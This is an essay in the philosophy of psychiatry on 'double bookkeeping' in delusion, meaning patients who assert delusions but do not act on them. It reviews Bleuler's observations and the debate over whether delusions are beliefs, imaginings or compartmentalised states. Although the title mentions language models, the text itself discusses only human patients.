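# Double Bookkeeping in Delusion: Asserted Beliefs That Do Not Guide Action, in Patients and in Language Models

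## The gap between saying and doing in delusion

In psychiatry, double bookkeeping means holding a delusion with conviction while living by the ordinary, shared view of the world that conflicts with it. Clinicians describe it mostly in schizophrenia. Parnas, Urfer-Parnas and Stephensen (2020), in *Double bookkeeping and schizophrenia spectrum*, give two examples from their practice in Copenhagen. A man in hospital claimed that the nurses were trying to poison him, but he gladly ate the food they served. Another patient, on an open ward, claimed that CIA agents surrounded the hospital and were waiting to kill him, yet he left the hospital to buy an ice cream at a kiosk, apparently undisturbed.

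Each of these reports is only a sentence or two long, and Parnas and colleagues do not record what the first man thought about the food as he ate it, or whether the second had some private reason to think the kiosk safe. But they find descriptions of the same pattern in the work of the French psychiatrists Pinel and Esquirol, well before it had a name, and they think most experienced clinicians would recognise it.

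### Bleuler's patients

The term "double bookkeeping" comes from the Swiss psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler, who introduced the concept of schizophrenia. In *Dementia Praecox or the Group of Schizophrenias*, first published in German in 1911, Bleuler (1950) wrote that patients carry on "a kind of 'double-entry bookkeeping' in many of their relationships". He meant that they know both the real state of affairs and the falsified one, and answer from either or both depending on the circumstances. To a patient, the same physician is Dr. N. at one moment and a former lover at another. Bleuler saw this most clearly in orientation, a person's grasp of time and place. A patient who had spoken almost nothing but jumbled words for years might still register everything that happened around him, to the day and hour.

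The phrase "double bookkeeping" at first described what patients know and how they answer. Bleuler's remarks about conduct come about seventy pages later, where he discusses how delusions relate to the rest of the personality and uses the term "splitting". Later writers used "double bookkeeping" for both. Bleuler never clearly defined the phrase, as Parnas and colleagues point out, and he proposed no mechanism for what it described.

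Eugen Bleuler observed that patients rather rarely acted as their delusions would logically require. The kings, popes and redeemers among his patients mostly did banal work, if they had the energy to do anything at all, whether they lived in institutions or in freedom. No "general" had ever tried to act according to his rank. Patients cursed the doctors as poisoners and a moment later asked them for a cigarette. They trusted the doctors to forward letters that accused those same doctors of stealing their mail.

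Bleuler also recorded exceptions. Some patients attacked their supposed persecutors, brought legal complaints against them or kept moving house to escape them. One woman went to the theatre every night for two years to speak to a man she imagined was her bridegroom, though he did not know her. Bleuler claimed only that such acts are rare relative to the number and duration of the delusions, and he gave no counts to support this.

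Two of his other observations complicate the picture. Sometimes patients keep acting on a delusion after they have given it up. One patient, who had believed for years that he was "the Lord", went on writing "The Lord" after his name even after he had corrected the idea. The gap also appears with ordinary wishes. A man who constantly begged for the key to his ward did not know what to do with it when he finally had it, and gave it back almost at once. His case could support the view that the patients' inaction comes from a general failure of drive.

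### Lying, self-deception and inconsistent opinions

A liar wants others to believe something he does not believe himself, so he usually has to act as if it were true. A man who only pretended that the nurses were poisoning him would push the plate away, at least while they were watching. Conviction can also remain after any reason to pretend has gone. Parnas and colleagues describe a woman in remission whose first psychotic episode had begun with a feeling that her telephone was bugged. In a teaching interview, she said she had no strange ideas. When the supervisor asked her afterwards why her telephone had been bugged in the first place, she said she still wondered about that.

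Philosophers usually describe self-deception as believing something agreeable because one wishes it were true, and keeping the evidence against it out of view. In double bookkeeping, a person can be aware of both the delusion and the ordinary view. For *Double bookkeeping in schizophrenia spectrum disorder*, Stephensen, Urfer-Parnas and Parnas (2023) interviewed 25 patients, of whom 24 described existing in two realities. One described a world everybody shares, where a table is a table, and a private world of visions and voices, and said it was easy to keep the two apart. Most of the patients could make that distinction without coming to doubt their psychotic experiences. The study excluded people in acute or agitated states, so we can learn little from it about the patients most likely to confuse the two worlds and act on the confusion. The contrast with self-deception concerns how the delusion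 and the ordinary view coexist. It doesn't settle where delusions come from, and Bleuler thought that wishes shaped some of them.

Double bookkeeping is harder to distinguish from simply holding inconsistent opinions. Parnas and colleagues mention a person who favours both an equal redistribution of wealth and unrestricted capitalism. The same ordinary rules of reasoning apply to both opinions, so a friend who points out the conflict puts that person under some pressure to drop one or reconcile them. Many deluded patients seem to feel no such pressure, but some do. One woman heard her absent mother talking about her and confronted her mother, who denied it. The daughter was distressed because she did not know whether to believe the voice or the denial.

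Bortolotti and Miyazono (2015), in *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions*, define double bookkeeping much more loosely, as conflicting commitments within one agent. They cite psychological research on everyday hypocrisy to show that it is not confined to delusions. Parnas and colleagues define it as living in two levels of reality at once, a definition that already assumes one explanation of the pattern. The more neutral description is a delusion held with conviction by someone who lives by the shared view that contradicts it. This excludes ordinary hypocrisy without assuming an explanation.

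### Delusion, belief and functional role

The glossary of the DSM-5, the 2013 edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, defines a delusion as "a false belief based on incorrect inference about external reality" that the person holds firmly despite what almost everyone else believes and despite "incontrovertible and obvious proof or evidence to the contrary". The definition excludes beliefs that other members of the person's culture ordinarily accept, such as articles of religious faith. A value judgement counts as a delusion only when it is extreme enough to defy credibility. A shorter definition elsewhere in the manual, quoted in *Understanding Schizophrenia* (Bellaar, 2016), omits falsity and faulty inference and describes delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence".

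Critics object to the glossary's mention of inference. Parnas and colleagues argue that many schizophrenic delusions are what the psychiatrist Karl Jaspers called primary delusions, which arise as immediate revelations and do not follow understandably from the patient's other experiences. A 22-year-old patient of theirs met some old friends in an amusement park, felt intensely happy, and on the way home suddenly thought he might be a saviour destined to bring peace to the world. His case contains no obvious inference that could have gone wrong.

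Another complaint is that the manual, by defining delusion as a fixed, false belief, groups together conditions that differ in whether patients typically show double bookkeeping. *Delusional disorder and its differentiation from schizophrenia* (Rossi Grauenfels, Henriksen and Nordgaard, 2026) reviews the classical case descriptions of delusional disorder, an illness in which a lasting delusion dominates and the personality stays largely intact. These patients fit their delusion into the world they share with everyone else and look for confirmation there. Double bookkeeping and the other marks of schizophrenic delusion were rare among them.

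The definition presupposes that a delusion is a belief, so quoting it cannot settle whether that is true. Bortolotti and Miyazono also call leading to action a diagnostic criterion for delusions, but the definition they quote has no clause about conduct.

Most philosophers in this debate understand belief through its functional role, meaning its typical causes and effects. Seeing or hearing rain, for example, typically causes the belief that it is raining. That belief leads the person to infer that the pavement is wet, perhaps to feel annoyed about a picnic, and to pick up an umbrella. Picking up the umbrella also depends on what the person wants, since someone who enjoys getting wet may believe just as firmly that it is raining and leave the umbrella at home. Action guidance is the part of a belief's role that produces behaviour that would make sense, given what the person wants, if the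 belief were true. It helps distinguish belief from related states such as imagination. In Bortolotti and Miyazono's example, someone who believes there is an untamed lion in the room may well run away, while someone who imagines one may stay in the chair.

### The argument from action guidance

Bortolotti and Miyazono set out the argument against the belief view in three lines:

- It is a constitutive feature of beliefs that they guide action.
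- Delusions do not guide action.
- Therefore, delusions are not beliefs.

"Constitutive" means that a state without the feature would not be a belief. Porcher, in *Delusion and Double Bookkeeping*, describes the first premise as an application of functionalism, the theory that a state is a belief because of its functional role, and the second as a clinical observation. He adds that one can build similar arguments on other parts of the role, such as inference or feeling. Bortolotti and Miyazono discuss one about evidence. A woman who believed that a man was in love with her kept the belief after he told her that he was not and could barely remember her. An opponent of the belief view can combine such cases with the failures of action to make a more persuasive argument than either would support alone.

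The argument is valid, but whether its premises are true depends on how strictly they are read. If beliefs must always produce fitting action, the first premise is false, since many ordinary beliefs never lead to action. If beliefs only tend to produce fitting action when desire, energy and opportunity are present, the premise is plausible, but a single failure to act is then weak evidence unless those conditions are shown to have held. The clinical premise is false of delusions in general, because people leave jobs, move cities and cut off their families because of them. It may be true of the patients who show double bookkeeping, but then the argument supports only the conclusion that some delusions are not beliefs.

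### Doing nothing, acting against, acting oddly

Three different things pass for a failure to act on a delusion, and they bear on the clinical premise in different ways.

One such gap is inaction. Bleuler knew patients with delusions of persecution who cursed now and then but for decades did nothing purposeful that might have brought them some peace. Inaction is stronger evidence of a gap when the delusion would require particular actions. A patient who claims to be a king but does ordinary work provides only weak evidence, because nothing strictly prevents a king from sweeping a floor. Some patients who claim to be dead do behave in keeping with the delusion, and Porcher mentions some who refuse to move, eat or shower. Their claim may seem to require even less than a claim to be king because, as Bellaar points out, speaking already contradicts it.

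In contrary action, however, the patient does something that the delusion gives strong reason to avoid. The poisoned-food and ice-cream cases are examples, as are the letters entrusted to the supposed thieves. These delusions could be true, and it is clear what acting on them would involve. Bellaar uses the food example to argue that the impossibility of bizarre delusions cannot explain double bookkeeping, because double bookkeeping also occurs when the claim could easily have been true.

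In other cases the delusion does lead the patient to act, but in an odd way. Parnas and colleagues compare two people who thought their tap water was toxic. A woman of 50 with delusional disorder complained to her doctor and the authorities, had the water inspected several times, and ended up believing in a conspiracy that included the mayor. A man with schizophrenia contacted nobody, but stored the water in special containers in "fresh air" before he drank it or cooked with it. They present him as an example of a quite different attitude to the same idea. His attitude was different, but he still went to some trouble to deal with water he took to be toxic. His delusion guided his action, along with a peculiar notion of how to clean water, so his case counts against the clinical premise.

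Contrary action is the hardest of these to explain for anyone who thinks the patient believes what he says. Inaction can have many causes, including listlessness, fear of the consequences and lack of opportunity. But eating is purposeful, and the man at the table is motivated enough to do it and appears to treat the food as ordinary food. Low motivation might explain why he never complained to the police about the nurses, but not why he enjoys their cooking.

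Someone who holds that delusions are beliefs could reply that perhaps he no longer minds dying, or that his illness has flattened his emotions so far that danger does not trouble him. Either would explain both his calm and his eating. But a man so indifferent to death should also be careless with traffic and fire, and one could check whether he is. Another reply is that he has two conflicting beliefs and the everyday one guides what he does at mealtimes. This fits his behaviour well, but it concedes that the delusion has no influence on him when it matters most, which is what made people doubt that it was a belief.

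### Which premise each view disputes

Doxasticists, who hold that delusions are beliefs, dispute both premises. They insist on the loose reading of "beliefs guide action" and add that the illnesses in question damage motivation. *Affective dimensions of the phenomenon of double bookkeeping in delusions* (2012) attributes patients' failure to act to avolition (a loss of drive), emotional disturbances, or surroundings that don't support them in acting on such a peculiar idea. Doxasticists also point to the many patients who do act. They can still accept that the pattern exists. *Delusions Are Beliefs (Just Not the Kind You Thought)* (2025) includes double bookkeeping among the common features of delusions and still defends the belief view.

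A second group of philosophers accept both premises, at least for patients who show double bookkeeping, and propose that these patients' delusions are a state other than belief. The candidates include imagination, acceptance (a policy of treating a claim as true in speech or reasoning, with or without belief) and an attitude midway between believing and imagining. These proposals have difficulty explaining patients who act on their delusions. An old case of Bleuler's gives them some support, since it shows that action does not require belief. Miss L. S., a patient of his colleague Forel, described creating a role for herself and acting in accordance with it "without precisely believing" that she was the person she portrayed. But she also said that this condition was distinct from her true delusions, though it bordered on them, so her testimony supports the proposals only in part.

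Part of this disagreement is about how to use the word "belief". Bortolotti and Miyazono distinguish revisionists, who reserve the word for states that respond to evidence and guide action, from conservatives, who use it as liberally as people ordinarily do. A conservative can accept every clinical observation and still call the delusion a belief. Revisionists would also have to stop counting many everyday convictions as beliefs.

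Defenders of in-between belief avoid that choice. They keep the functional picture and treat action guidance as one disposition among several. A patient who asserts the delusion, argues for it and eats the food has some of the dispositions typical of belief and lacks others. They therefore reject the argument's final step. In their view, the missing dispositions do not show that he disbelieves the delusion or that he believes it, and neither description fits him.

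Phenomenological psychiatrists, who start from the structure of the patient's experience, keep the clinical premise for schizophrenia. They explain it by saying that the delusion belongs to a second reality, where the evidence and practical demands of the shared world do not apply. The judge Daniel Paul Schreber, the most famous patient in the literature, said much the same of his own delusions. Parnas and colleagues write that primary delusions are "usually never enacted", which is hard to reconcile with the man and his water containers unless his delusion was of another kind. On this approach, whether the patient believes the delusion is a much less interesting question. Porcher, who is sympathetic to the approach, would rather ask what gives rise to the experience and why the patient interprets it as he does.

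## The view that delusions are beliefs that fail to produce action

Psychiatry textbooks describe delusions as beliefs, and cognitive scientists who study how delusions form mostly assume the same. But in *The causal role argument against doxasticism about delusions*, Miyazono and Bortolotti (2014) describe this view, called doxasticism, as not very popular among philosophers. They begin their defence of it with reasons that do not depend on how patients act.

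The plainest reason to count delusions as beliefs is that patients sincerely assert them. People do not normally sincerely assert things they are only imagining. Patients also regard their delusions as beliefs. Miyazono and Bortolotti discuss LA-O, a woman who denied that her left hand was hers, and are sure that, if asked, she would say she believed this. Many psychiatrists, who know their patients' habits and preferences well, also judge that their patients' delusions are beliefs.

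Doxasticism also helps to explain why delusions are symptoms of illness, since a healthy person can imagine that their hand belongs to somebody else. And it distinguishes delusions from similar symptoms. A hallucination is a perceptual state. People with jargon aphasia, a language disorder, say strange things because their language is impaired, not because they hold strange beliefs. People with obsessive thoughts about germs are more aware than deluded patients of how odd their thoughts are, which suggests that they don't really believe they are contaminated. But they often wash their hands for hours. If they do not believe they are contaminated, then much behaviour can come from something other than belief, and behaviour alone is a poor test of what someone believes.

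Opponents of doxasticism can explain much of this. The philosopher Greg Currie holds that a delusion is an imagining that the patient mistakes for a belief. His account also predicts that LA-O would sincerely say she believes the hand is not hers, and mistaking an imagining for a belief would itself be a symptom. These considerations make doxasticism the natural starting point, but they don't rule out its rivals. Doxasticism still needs an answer to the argument from action guidance.

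### Delusions that people act on

One answer is that many delusions do guide action. Porcher reports that Tim Bayne and Elisabeth Pacherie, who published a defence of doxasticism in 2005, argued that some patients' behaviour supports calling their delusions beliefs. Miyazono and Bortolotti collected some extreme cases. One man believed he had a second head that belonged to his wife's gynaecologist. He attacked it with an axe, then tried to shoot it, and was hospitalised with gunshot wounds. Another man, whose skin looked scaly, believed there was a lizard inside his body and injured himself trying to remove it with a knife.

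How much these acts disrupt a person's life helps to distinguish belief from imagination. *In Defence of Modest Doxasticism About Delusions* (Bortolotti, 2011) considers the suggestion that imagining something could drive behaviour as well as believing it does. Someone absorbed in a film about aliens may feel real fear and recoil from the screen, but the reaction ends soon after the film does, and it clashes with the person's awareness that the aliens are not real. The upheavals that persecutory delusions cause, such as moving to another city, last far longer. People with these delusions also take smaller precautions, such as avoiding places that seem threatening, which a clinician looking for dramatic acts could easily overlook.

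Miyazono and Bortolotti mention a standard example of double bookkeeping: LU, a young woman who said she was dead although she accepted that dead people cannot move or talk. But the original case report, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Delusion* (2009), describes her as tearful and very anxious to find out whether the hospital was heaven. She said she could not kiss her boyfriend because it felt strange. The strangeness may have come from the same disturbance that produced the delusion, so it isn't clear that the delusion caused her to avoid him. Still, her distress about heaven makes good sense if she believed she had died.

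Porcher also cites a survey in which 77 per cent of deluded patients had acted on their delusions in the month before admission. But none of this explains the patients who eat the food. Bortolotti herself points out that people with the same delusion can behave very differently. In the Capgras delusion, a person claims that an impostor has replaced someone close to them. One man may attack the woman he says has replaced his wife, while another is friendly to her, even flirts with her, and does nothing to find his real wife. A doxasticist who thinks both men believe the same thing has to explain what is different about the second.

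### Ordinary beliefs that people do not act on

The other answer concerns the premise that beliefs guide action. Bortolotti argued in her 2009 book *Delusions and Other Irrational Beliefs*, and again in the 2011 paper, that philosophers idealise belief. Ordinary beliefs often fit badly with one another, lack support, persist despite evidence against them and have no effect on what people do. She thinks delusions are irrational in roughly the same ways, though usually to a greater degree or in more ways at once. If delusions can't count as beliefs because they are irrational, then many ordinary convictions can't count as beliefs either. Bortolotti calls this the double-standards objection.

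The objection works well against anyone who demands that beliefs be rational. How well it works against the argument from action guidance depends on whether ordinary people fail to act on their beliefs the way deluded patients do. Most everyday failures are omissions, such as believing that one should exercise and staying on the sofa. Smoking is a closer parallel, because the smoker does something he believes is deadly. But he thinks that any one cigarette adds very little to the danger, the harm is decades away and the pleasure is immediate, so his belief and desires together explain why he smokes it. It is much harder to find a healthy person who sincerely says that his soup contains a lethal poison and then enjoys it.

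Bortolotti responds with a more modest notion of belief. On this notion, a belief is a state that is meaningfully related to a person's other mental states, has some sensitivity to evidence and can lead to action in some of the relevant circumstances. The person can also defend it with reasons if it is the sort of belief that people argue about. The main sign of belief is that the person endorses its content. By this standard, a dog believes that the squirrel ran up the oak tree, and a patient who suspects the nurses but eats their food believes that they are poisoning her. Bortolotti prefers this notion to one on which belief comes in degrees, partly because judgements about a patient's autonomy and responsibility often depend on whether the patient has the belief.

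The modest notion is plausible for ordinary beliefs, but the phrase "some of the relevant circumstances" makes it very permissive. Bortolotti and Miyazono do exclude attitudes that have no impact on behaviour at all. But asserting a delusion is itself behaviour, and Miyazono and Bortolotti argue for doxasticism partly on the grounds that patients talk as if they seriously believed their delusions. Almost any delusion that a clinician hears about will therefore pass this test. Opponents of doxasticism want to know whether the delusion influences anything besides talk.

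### Beliefs that do not do their job

Miyazono and Bortolotti also offer a theory on which a belief might not influence action at all and still be a belief. They start by separating what a thing is from how we detect it. A broken thermometer makes it hard to tell how warm a room is, but the room still has a temperature. Similarly, people usually recognise beliefs by their effects, so a belief without those effects would be hard to recognise, but that does not mean it could not exist.

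They prefer teleo-functionalism, which defines a mental state by what it is supposed to do, not by what it actually does. Evolutionary history determines what it is supposed to do. A kidney's function is to filter waste from the blood because natural selection favoured ancestral kidneys for doing that, and a diseased kidney that filters nothing is still a kidney. On a simple version of the theory, beliefs are states whose function is to represent the world accurately and guide action. A delusion that does neither could be a malfunctioning belief.

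Natural selection did not act on individual beliefs, so the theory has to assign these functions to the mechanisms that produce beliefs and the mechanisms that use them. Delusions count as beliefs if the mechanisms that produce and use ordinary beliefs also produce and use delusions, whether or not those mechanisms are working properly.

Miyazono and Bortolotti have reasonable evidence about how delusions form. People with the Capgras delusion show a reduced skin response to faces and respond no differently to familiar and unfamiliar ones, which suggests that the delusion begins with an abnormal experience of a loved one's face. In schizophrenia, a disturbance in dopamine transmission may make trivial events seem important, and the delusion explains why they seem so. In both accounts, the patient forms a conviction in response to experience, as people ordinarily do. But double bookkeeping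 concerns how a delusion is used, and evidence about how it formed doesn't show whether it ever reaches the mechanisms that turn beliefs into action, such as when the patient picks up his fork. Miyazono and Bortolotti acknowledge that they need to know more about both how delusions form and how they are used, and they claim only that their theory allows delusions to be beliefs.

Clutton, in *A new defence of doxasticism about delusions*, also abandons the rules about what a belief must do, and instead makes belief depend on conscious experience. This view fits patients who feel wholly convinced but do nothing. However, Noordhof, in *Doxasticism and Delusion*, raises a problem for identifying belief by a characteristic feeling. If you feel convinced that the bridge you are crossing is about to collapse, you should at least become anxious and walk faster. If feeling convinced has effects like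 these, it is still just as puzzling that the man eating his lunch is calm.

### How motivation can fail

According to the motivational explanation, the most developed doxastic account, patients believe their delusions but lack something else that action requires. A man who believes that the nurses are poisoning him will complain to the police only if he also wants to stay alive, forms the intention to complain, keeps it in mind for long enough and thinks the effort is worthwhile. On this view, illness or circumstances can interrupt this sequence at any point. *Affective dimensions of the phenomenon of double bookkeeping in delusions*, by Bortolotti and the psychiatrist Matthew Broome, distinguishes failing to acquire the motivation to act from failing to maintain it, and Miyazono and Bortolotti describe how each could happen.

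The patient may never form the intention to act. Conflicting attitudes towards the delusion may give him incompatible goals, so he does nothing. If he has flat affect, a reduction in emotional response, he may know that complaining would make him safer but not want safety enough to act. Depression often accompanies schizophrenia, and if he feels hopeless, he may see no point in trying. Many patients also lose confidence in their competence, so he may want to complain but doubt that he could manage it.

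In other cases the patient forms the goal and then loses it. The psychologist Chris Frith proposed that some patients have trouble representing their own goals, which leaves them poor at starting actions on their own, though they can still respond to what is in front of them. Avolition prevents people from turning what they feel or want into purposeful activity. The patient's conviction may also rise and fall, so he may have a reason to act on Monday that he no longer has on Tuesday.

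A patient's surroundings can also keep him from acting on a delusion. Bayne and Pacherie suggested that patients may not act because they know they could be held in hospital against their will. An isolated patient has fewer opportunities to act and nobody to encourage him, and the people he does meet will discourage him from acting on the delusion. Some delusions, such as the delusion of being dead, cannot be fully acted on.

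All of this is plausible for schizophrenia, where loss of motivation is common, and it would be surprising if that loss spared only delusional beliefs. But some of the factors listed weaken the belief itself. A patient whose conviction fades believes the delusion less, and one with conflicting attitudes towards it may partly believe the opposite. These are reasonable explanations of double bookkeeping, but they partly support the opponents of doxasticism. Flat affect, avolition, depression and fear of commitment are better tests of the motivational explanation, because a patient can have them and still be completely convinced.

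### The poisoned food in numbers

Bortolotti applies this explanation to the patient who says that the nurses are poisoning her but eats the food anyway. The simple calculation below helps show how much the explanation can account for. Its figures are invented, and only their relative size matters.

Suppose a patient thinks there is a 90 per cent probability that his lunch is poisoned. Eating a poisoned lunch would do him 1,000 units of harm, representing death or grave illness, and eating a safe one would do him none. Refusing lunch would do him 10 units of harm, from some hours of hunger and an argument with the staff. The expected harm from eating is 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 units, compared with 10 from refusing, so he should refuse. Eating is better only if he puts the probability of poison below 10 ÷ 1,000, or 1 per cent.

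Now suppose he could also complain to the police by letter. He expects the nurses to find other ways of poisoning him, and ending this continuing danger is worth another 900 units to him. He thinks a complaint has a 2 per cent chance of ending it, so complaining is worth 0.02 × 900 = 18 units. Writing the letter takes 5 units of effort. If he is healthy apart from the delusion, he should write it.

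The table shows what happens to both decisions when one thing changes at a time.

| What changes | Complaint: expected benefit and cost | Lunch: expected cost of eating and of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 and 5: he complains | 900 and 10: he refuses |
| Avolition makes every effort five times as costly | 18 and 25: he does not complain | 900 and 50: he refuses |
| Depression cuts the chance of success he sees in a complaint to 0.2 per cent | 1.8 and 5: he does not complain | 900 and 10: he refuses |
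| He fears that making trouble will prolong his stay, at a cost of 20 units | 18 and 25: he does not complain | 900 and 30: he refuses |
| Flat affect cuts his concern for his own safety to a tenth | 1.8 and 5: he does not complain | 90 and 10: he refuses |

Each change is enough to stop him from complaining, but none gets him to eat, even in the second row, which counts every downside of refusing, including hunger, as effort. Complaining was only slightly worthwhile to begin with, because the benefit was uncertain and the effort was immediate. Refusing the lunch takes almost no effort and avoids an immediate danger.

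A general loss of motivation also leaves the order of the options unchanged. If the patient cares a tenth as much about everything, eating is still ninety times as bad for him as refusing (90 units against 1). For him to eat, the illness would have to remove nearly all of his concern about being poisoned but leave his appetite and his dislike of arguments unchanged. Someone who had only lost motivation would be more likely to leave the food untouched.

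*Delusions Are Beliefs (Just Not the Kind You Thought)*, a 2025 paper by Rajeev Dutta in *Análisis Filosófico*, contains the same objection without the numbers. Dutta accepts that symptoms such as avolition could explain why patients fail to act on a delusion, but he denies that these symptoms explain why patients act inappropriately given what they claim to believe.

The simplest of several doxasticist responses is that the patient is hungry and the ward serves no other food. This matters little for a single lunch, but a man who refuses every meal will eventually starve. If he is certain to die without food, refusing has an expected loss of the full 1,000 units and eating has an expected loss of 900, so he should risk eating. This would be a good explanation for a patient who sniffed at his food, ate as little as possible and asked visitors for sealed biscuits, but it fits badly with the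 man whom Parnas and colleagues describe as eating gladly. One could test it by offering such a patient the same meal in a sealed package. If he believes what he says and eats only because he must, he should strongly prefer the package.

A better response is to look more closely at what he believes. He claims that the nurses are trying to poison him, but he may expect them to fail. He may think that the poison is weak, or that he has become immune to it after months of eating there without falling ill. If he gives a poisoned lunch only a 1 per cent chance of harming him seriously, the expected loss from eating falls to 0.9 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 9 units, slightly less than the loss from refusing. So he can be convinced of the plot and still have good reason to eat. Doxasticism could then hold in his case without any failure of motivation, because eating would no longer conflict with his delusion.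 Whether this explanation is true depends on what he would say if someone asked why he was not afraid to eat.

The doxasticist could also use Frith's idea. A plate of food prompts eating by habit, whereas pushing it away requires the patient to remember a goal of his own and act on it. If he has trouble acting on his own goals, he might eat even though he believes the food is dangerous. I think this is the most promising way to extend the motivational explanation to contrary action, since it makes eating the easy option. But if he believes the food is poisoned, the sight of it should prompt fear as well as appetite, and the doxasticist must also explain why it doesn't. The idea is also less convincing for the patient who left the hospital to buy an ice cream, because there was no ice cream in front of him to prompt the action.

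Finally, his conviction might drop at mealtimes. On these figures it would have to fall from 90 per cent to below 1 per cent and recover afterwards, so he would not believe the food was poisoned while he was eating it. That may be true of some patients, but it contradicts the claim that he eats while believing that the food is poisoned.

Miyazono and Bortolotti acknowledge that doxasticists still have to show that impaired motivation is a more plausible explanation than its rivals, as well as a coherent one. It is a strong candidate for explaining why patients don't complain, write letters or carry out their supposed royal duties. To explain why a patient enjoys a meal he says is poisoned, doxasticists need a more specific account of what he expects the poison to do, or of a second belief that guides him when he eats.

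### Beliefs in two compartments

Dutta develops the idea of a second belief by dividing beliefs into two compartments according to their function. A belief is in the implicit compartment if the person is disposed to treat it as true when acting without reflection, and in the explicit compartment if the person is disposed to endorse it and defend it in argument. A belief can be in both, but a person can also hold a belief in one compartment and its opposite in the other. Dutta does not claim that the compartments correspond to separate structures in the brain.

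Dutta's everyday examples make the division plausible. A woman in therapy for a fear of spiders may come to argue sincerely that spiders are not deadly and still scream when she sees one. Her explicit belief has changed, but changing the implicit one takes gradual exposure to spiders. Dutta counts the implicit state as a belief, not merely an instinct, because people can reason with it. For example, a man who has never heard of tigers may judge on sight that one is dangerous and then use that judgement to choose a different way home.

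A delusion can be in the explicit compartment, the implicit one, both, or neither. If it is in both, the patient argues for the delusion and acts on it. If it is in neither, he is well or in remission. If it is only in the implicit compartment, he behaves as if it were true but denies it, which Dutta thinks can happen in the early stages of schizophrenia and in healthy people with unconscious prejudices. In double bookkeeping, the explicit compartment contains the delusion and the implicit one contains the ordinary view. The patient says the CIA is waiting outside, but goes out for ice cream because he implicitly believes nobody is there.

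Dutta's account is also unusual in holding that emotional and practical considerations can motivate beliefs, and that they always play a part in delusions. He draws on the philosopher Susanna Rinard, who argues that practical benefits can be good reasons for belief. In one of her examples, a patient has a 25 per cent chance of surviving an illness, which rises to 45 per cent if he believes that he will survive. On Dutta's account, a man who feels chronically tense and cut off from other people might come to believe that the FBI is following him because it would explain the feeling. Evidence against the belief does little to change it because he didn't form it in response to evidence.

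Dutta also requires that a delusion be contrary to the evidence and harmful to the person overall. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how someone who gives up a long-held delusion of being a famous television broadcaster may become depressed and even suicidal. If that person was better off with the conviction, Dutta's definition seems to imply that it was never a delusion. He can reply that a clinician could have found the person something better to believe, but then whether a belief is a delusion depends on what else the person could have believed.

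The compartments explain the poisoned lunch more easily than weak motivation does, since the patient eats on the basis of a belief that the food is safe. But Dutta describes implicit beliefs as resistant to evidence and explicit beliefs as more responsive to it, as in the spider example, and double bookkeeping reverses this pattern. The patient's explicit belief resists the evidence, while his implicit belief fits it. Dutta allows that the division is not absolute and that beliefs can pass from one compartment to the other, but he leaves for future work how a delusion gets into the explicit compartment. He would also have to explain why it does not stay in the implicit one.

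His account makes a testable prediction. If the ordinary view guides only unreflective action, making a patient stop and think should bring his behaviour into line with his delusion. A man reminded of the poison as he lifts his fork should put it down. But Bleuler's patients entrusted their letters to the supposed mail thieves, which suggests that reflection does not always have this effect. Handing over a letter may be a habit, but these patients had just been writing about why they should not do it.

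## The view that delusions are imaginings, acceptances or a mixed attitude

If the ordinary view of the world guides what a patient does, and the delusion guides mainly what he says, perhaps only the ordinary view is a belief. But then what is the delusion? Porcher (2018), in *The Doxastic Status of Delusion and the Limits of Folk Psychology*, quotes the most radical answer, from the psychiatrist German Berrios, who called delusions "empty speech-acts that disguise themselves as beliefs". On Berrios's view, a patient who says that she is dead has not really described herself or anything else. But some patients reason quite competently from their delusions, which would be hard to do if the delusions meant nothing. When researchers asked JK, a woman who said she was dead, whether feeling her heart beat was evidence that she was alive, she replied that it could not be, since she was dead and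 had such feelings anyway.

Most anti-doxasticists therefore accept that the delusion has a content and look for an attitude towards it other than belief.

### An imagining mistaken for a belief

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011), a person can imagine something without thinking it is true. Sinhababu notes in *Imagination and Belief* that he can daydream about being Spider-Man while believing that he is not.

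Currie (2000), in *Imagination, Delusion and Hallucinations*, applied this difference to delusions. He started from Frith's claim that a loss of the sense of agency, the sense of producing one's own thoughts and movements, is central to schizophrenia. Healthy people can usually tell that they are imagining something because they are aware of making it up. A patient without that awareness may imagine that an impostor has replaced his wife, take the thought to come from the world, and conclude that he believes it. Currie explained hallucinations similarly, as imaginings that patients mistake for perceptions. He developed the account of delusions with Jon Jureidini and Ian Ravenscroft.

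The account fits double bookkeeping well. The patient asserts the delusion sincerely because he thinks he believes it, but he does little about it because imaginings seldom lead to action. He also tolerates its conflict with everything else he knows, as the daydreamer does. Currie and Ravenscroft wrote of imaginings that "it is of their nature to coexist with the beliefs they contradict". A few patients describe something like this, such as the man who felt he was "concocting a story".

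If the patient mistakes an imagining for a belief, that explains what he says, but it should also change how he thinks and acts. Noordhof, in *Delusion and Non-Doxasticism*, considers a patient who takes himself to believe the delusion and also knows that he has beliefs that contradict it. As far as this patient can tell, he holds two contradictory beliefs, and people who notice that usually try to resolve the conflict. One of the two is really an imagining, but he doesn't know that, so it doesn't explain why he leaves the conflict unresolved. If Currie answers that the patient is too distracted to resolve it, a doxasticist can explain two contradictory beliefs in the same way.

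Action raises the same problem. A man who thinks he believes that an impostor has replaced his wife should wonder what has happened to her and whether the impostor means him harm. Currie himself acknowledged that someone who believes that he believes something is likely to end up believing it.

In *Imagination and delusion*, the philosopher Neil Levy thinks that imaginings tend to become beliefs even in healthy people. Guides for people who want to "channel" spirits tell novices to stop asking whether they are producing the voices themselves, and some who begin by pretending apparently end up convinced. Levy also describes a man who at first denied accusations that he had abused his daughters, tried on his pastor's advice to imagine what might have happened, and eventually confessed to the police. If healthy people can come to believe what they imagine, Currie has to explain why patients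 who have trouble recognising their own imaginings do not.

Levy's experimental evidence is weaker than his examples. In a 1985 study, Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked people to tell genuine suicide notes from fake ones, and warned them that the feedback on their performance would be bogus. The feedback still influenced how well they thought they had done. Noordhof suggests that they used the feedback as a starting point for guessing how well they had done. A suggested figure influences people's estimates of the population of Chicago in the same way, even if they think the figure is silly. They adjust their estimates away from the figure, which they would have no reason to do if they believed it.

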